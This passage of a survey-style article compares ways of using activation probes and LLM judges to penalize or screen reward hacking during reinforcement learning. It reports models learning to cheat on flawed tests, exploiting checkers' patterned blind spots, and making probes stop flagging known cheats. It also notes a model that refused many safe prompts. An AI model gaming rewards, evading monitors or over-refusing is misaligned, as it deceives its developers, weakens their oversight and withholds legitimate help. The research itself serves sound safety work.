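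Half-successful cheats are a less likely explanation here, since the filter removed attempts for opening the file whether or not they solved the puzzle. But screening didn't train the model to stop opening it. The penalty also had an advantage it wouldn't have on most tasks. Each prompt gave a range for the target number, and the target was always the lowest number in it, so a model that stopped reading the file could learn an easy, permitted way to get full reward.

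### Three tasks and three ways to apply a checker

The November 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used three tasks, each with ten seeds per setting. The first was the coding task. In the second, the model answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, and it earned half credit for agreeing with a wrong one. In the third, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to detail, so the model could score higher by inventing facts.

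The researchers deliberately gave the checkers little information about the loopholes. The coding probe was trained to recognize deception using unrelated datasets, and the judge's instructions described cheating only in general terms. When the penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer, the model still learned to cheat in most coding runs.

They then compared three ways to apply the checkers on the coding task. A proportional penalty grows with the checker's score, so almost every answer loses some reward. A threshold penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of answers that score above a cutoff, while screening drops those answers.

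Weak penalties failed because the model still gained reward by cheating. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but 40% of runs degenerated at the strongest setting, a proportional penalty at twice the correctness reward. In these runs, the model did not cheat in the usual sense, but it solved less than half as many problems as before training.

The size of the penalty may explain this. At that strength, an answer loses 6 points times its score. A correct answer with a score of 0.5 loses 3 points and ends up with a reward of 0.5, the same as a wrong answer with a score of 0. In the runs, the average deduction was close to the whole reward for correctness, so the model learned mainly from the checker and hardly at all from the tests. A strong penalty like this can also teach a model to satisfy the checker while keeping the penalized behaviour.

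Screening put less pressure on the checker. It worked well with probes, whose readings of the model's activations stayed stable throughout training. In some screened runs the model still learned to cheat, because the probe had missed certain cheats from the start. With judges, screening had no advantage over penalties. One likely reason is that training changes the network that a probe reads, while a judge is a separate model that stays the same.

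For the other two tasks, the researchers combined several improvements: lower thresholds that catch more violations, easier prompts, screening for the probes, and a more capable model for the judges. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to training without a checker.

| Task and checker | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction in cheating | −22.4 |
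| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

The improved judges removed nearly all of the extra cheating on both tasks. The biography probe still performed poorly because it caught only about 30% of the invented biographies in training, compared with 68% in its tests. For that probe, screening and easier prompts made the results slightly worse, so the advice to screen with probes doesn't hold for every task.

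Easier problems reduced cheating on the coding task even without a checker. The model learned to cheat in every run on the standard problems, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, about half of which it could already solve. GRPO's formula explains part of this, because it rewards cheating less when the model often succeeds honestly. In a group of four answers with one unpenalized cheat, the cheat's advantage is 2.25 if the other answers are all wrong, 1.5 if one is correct, 0.75 if two are, and zero if all three are.

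### Why the two studies recommend different things

In the December study, penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did, including when a probe was the detector. A year later, the same researchers recommended screening when the detector is a probe. The two studies used the same model and almost the same coding task but differed in other ways.

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
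| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Examples used to train the main probe | Cheats on this kind of task | Deception in unrelated datasets |
| Judge's instructions | Described this loophole | Described cheating in general |

The probe is probably the most important difference between the two studies. The December probe was trained on answers that exploited this loophole and two similar ones, and the model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs with a penalty. In November, the researchers also tested a probe trained on cheats from three earlier runs of the coding task. A penalty based on this probe suppressed cheating well, with no failures when they repeated those three runs. Both studies therefore indicate that a penalty can work when the checker is designed to detect the kind of cheating that occurs. Khalifa and colleagues found the same with their flat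 penalties, where software could identify every cheat.

A penalty pushes the model toward the checker's weak points throughout training, so a checker that works for 200 steps may fail by step 400. Perfect screening also did worse with longer training. It left 0.9% cheating in the first study and failed in four of ten runs in the second.

A developer with an accurate, specific checker should therefore usually penalize. If the only available checker is a probe trained on loosely related behaviour, screening is safer, preferably with a low threshold that also removes failed and half-successful attempts. However, this advice rests mostly on one 4-billion-parameter model, and the November study found no intervention that eliminated cheating without reducing performance.

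### When a 90% accurate checker is good enough

A checker's accuracy determines whether cheating pays. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time, its errors are random, and the penalty is 3. A cheat starts with 3.5 points and loses 3 of them 90% of the time:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When cheating started to spread in the coding runs, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for code that compiles, plus 3 points 35% of the time, and the checker wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts:

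0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest attempts therefore earn more than cheating on average, but not on difficult problems. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 points and a cheat earns 0.8. The two rewards are equal when the model solves the problem in 20% of its attempts, so below that rate training still favours cheating.

With a checker that is right only 70% of the time, a cheat earns 1.4 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.65. Honest attempts would have to succeed 60% of the time to score as well as cheating. A larger penalty can partly compensate for the checker's errors. At 90% accuracy, a penalty of 4 gives a cheat an average of −0.1 points and an honest failure 0.1, so cheating scores worse than honest effort even on impossible problems. However, each false alarm then takes 4 points from an honest answer.

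In the December experiments, one of the three runs with a 90% accurate random checker learned to cheat. The researchers traced this to the same arithmetic, since cheats earned more on average than wrong answers, and suggested that a penalty of 4 might fix it.

### Random and patterned errors

These calculations assume that the checker's errors are random. Suppose instead that the 10% of cheats it misses all have the same style. Cheating still earns 0.8 points on average at first. But a cheat in the missed style earns 3.5 points and any other cheat earns 0.5, so training makes the missed style more common. Once that style accounts for more than a quarter of all cheats, cheating earns more on average than trying. If every cheat has that style, a checker that caught 90% of cheats before training catches none.

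The model can't learn from random errors in this way, because the same answer might pass once and fail the next time. Wong and colleagues found that checkers that made random errors, with 70% or 90% accuracy, did at least as well as their standard probe and judge, which had scored 76% and 86% in tests before training. Those tests also didn't distinguish between two judges that scored about 85%, although models trained with one later solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the other.

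Research on checkers that grade answers for correctness supports the same conclusion, even though there may be no cheating. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, wrongly accepts a share u of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share v of good ones. A good answer then earns 1 − v on average and a bad one u, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 1 − u − v. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random errors multiply the training signal by this factor, and that dividing by the standard deviation has a further effect. With 10% errors of each kind, the factor is 0.8. With 50%, it is zero, and the reward doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

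Models can learn surprisingly well from such rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, so tolerance for wrong rewards varies a lot between models.

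The direction of random errors also matters, and in two studies wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. Wrongly rejecting 10% of the good answers reduced this to 47.8%, and wrongly accepting 10% of the bad ones reduced it to 46.8%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested random errors on Python problems, with five runs per setting. According to the survey, when errors were frequent enough to shrink the signal to 0.3, accuracy fell from 20.8% to 16.0% if most errors were wrong rejections and to 14.6% if most were wrong acceptances.

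Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also described by Gupta and Joshi, training with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

Errors that the model can't exploit, such as a wrong entry in the answer key, do less harm than errors it can exploit, but more than some earlier studies suggested. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that many of the supposedly wrong labels in one influential test of robustness were correct. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were actually wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

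Errors that follow a pattern can even help. In the December study, the probe judged only 80% of the answers correctly during training, yet its penalty eliminated cheating. The random checker with 90% accuracy left an average cheating rate of 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have picked up early signs of cheating. If so, some of its false alarms were answers that replaced the tests without quite meeting the definition of a cheat. Perfect screening failed to remove that behaviour.

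### Acting on the reward, the advantage or the loss

Trainers can also shrink a flagged answer's advantage, a middle way between dropping the answer and penalizing it. In the group of four, halving the cheat's advantage would leave it at +0.75. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) scales advantages according to how strongly the model's activations match a pattern associated with shortcuts. Scaling worked better than subtracting a fixed amount because it acted mainly on cheats with high rewards and left answers with rewards near zero almost unchanged. According to the survey, the method reduced cheating by a small Phi model from 99.9% to 24.9%. That is a large improvement, but the best penalties left much less cheating on other tasks.

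A developer can also put the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In the reward, the checker's score is a fixed number, and the penalty makes answers with high scores less likely. Putting the penalty in the loss also lets training calculate how the model's weights affect the score and adjust them to lower it directly. This is possible only with a checker that reads the model's own activations, such as a probe.

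In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used programming problems with flawed tests to compare dropping flagged samples with penalizing them. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for 720 steps, with three seeds per setting. All the checkers read the model's activations, and the researchers froze the checkers before training.

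Reward penalties based on two of the checkers kept cheating near zero in all six runs. The models also solved more problems honestly than those trained without a checker. A penalty based on a third, cruder checker failed because the checker also flagged ordinary text. The researchers stopped that run at step 90, after the reward had fallen to zero.

Loss penalties were much less reliable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried four checkers across 12 runs, and cheating stayed near zero to the end in only two. In some of the others, it stayed low for about 300 steps before it rose. Each checker had a single fixed penalty weight, so a different weight might have worked better.

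The loss penalties also affected the checkers. After training, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran 278 known cheating answers through each model. The checkers still flagged nearly all of them in models trained with the reward penalties, but at their original thresholds they flagged none in models trained with the loss penalties, even in the two runs where cheating had stayed low. At least one checker still scored cheating passages higher than honest ones almost every time, so it might have worked again with a new threshold.

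Fel and colleagues saw a similar difference on their number puzzles, although both kinds of penalty stopped the model from opening the file. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when the loss penalty was included, but stayed between 87% and 90% with reward penalties alone (guessing would give 50%). A new probe trained on the final model was at least 97% accurate in every case. These runs lasted only 150 updates, which may be why the loss penalty still controlled the behaviour.

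In tests on harmful requests, with one run per setting, training with a reward based on activations reduced a Mistral model's harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.01, while an earlier method that used a loss penalty reduced it to 0.16. But the model trained with the reward answered only 80% of safe prompts that sounded risky, compared with 98% for the model trained with the penalty, so part of its advantage came from refusing more.

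Reward penalties can still make a checker less effective. In one coding run by Wong and colleagues, a probe with a low threshold initially flagged about 60% of answers. The model never learned to cheat, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But the share of cheats the probe caught in a stored set of known examples had fallen from 89% to 48%, a decline that the training results didn't reveal.
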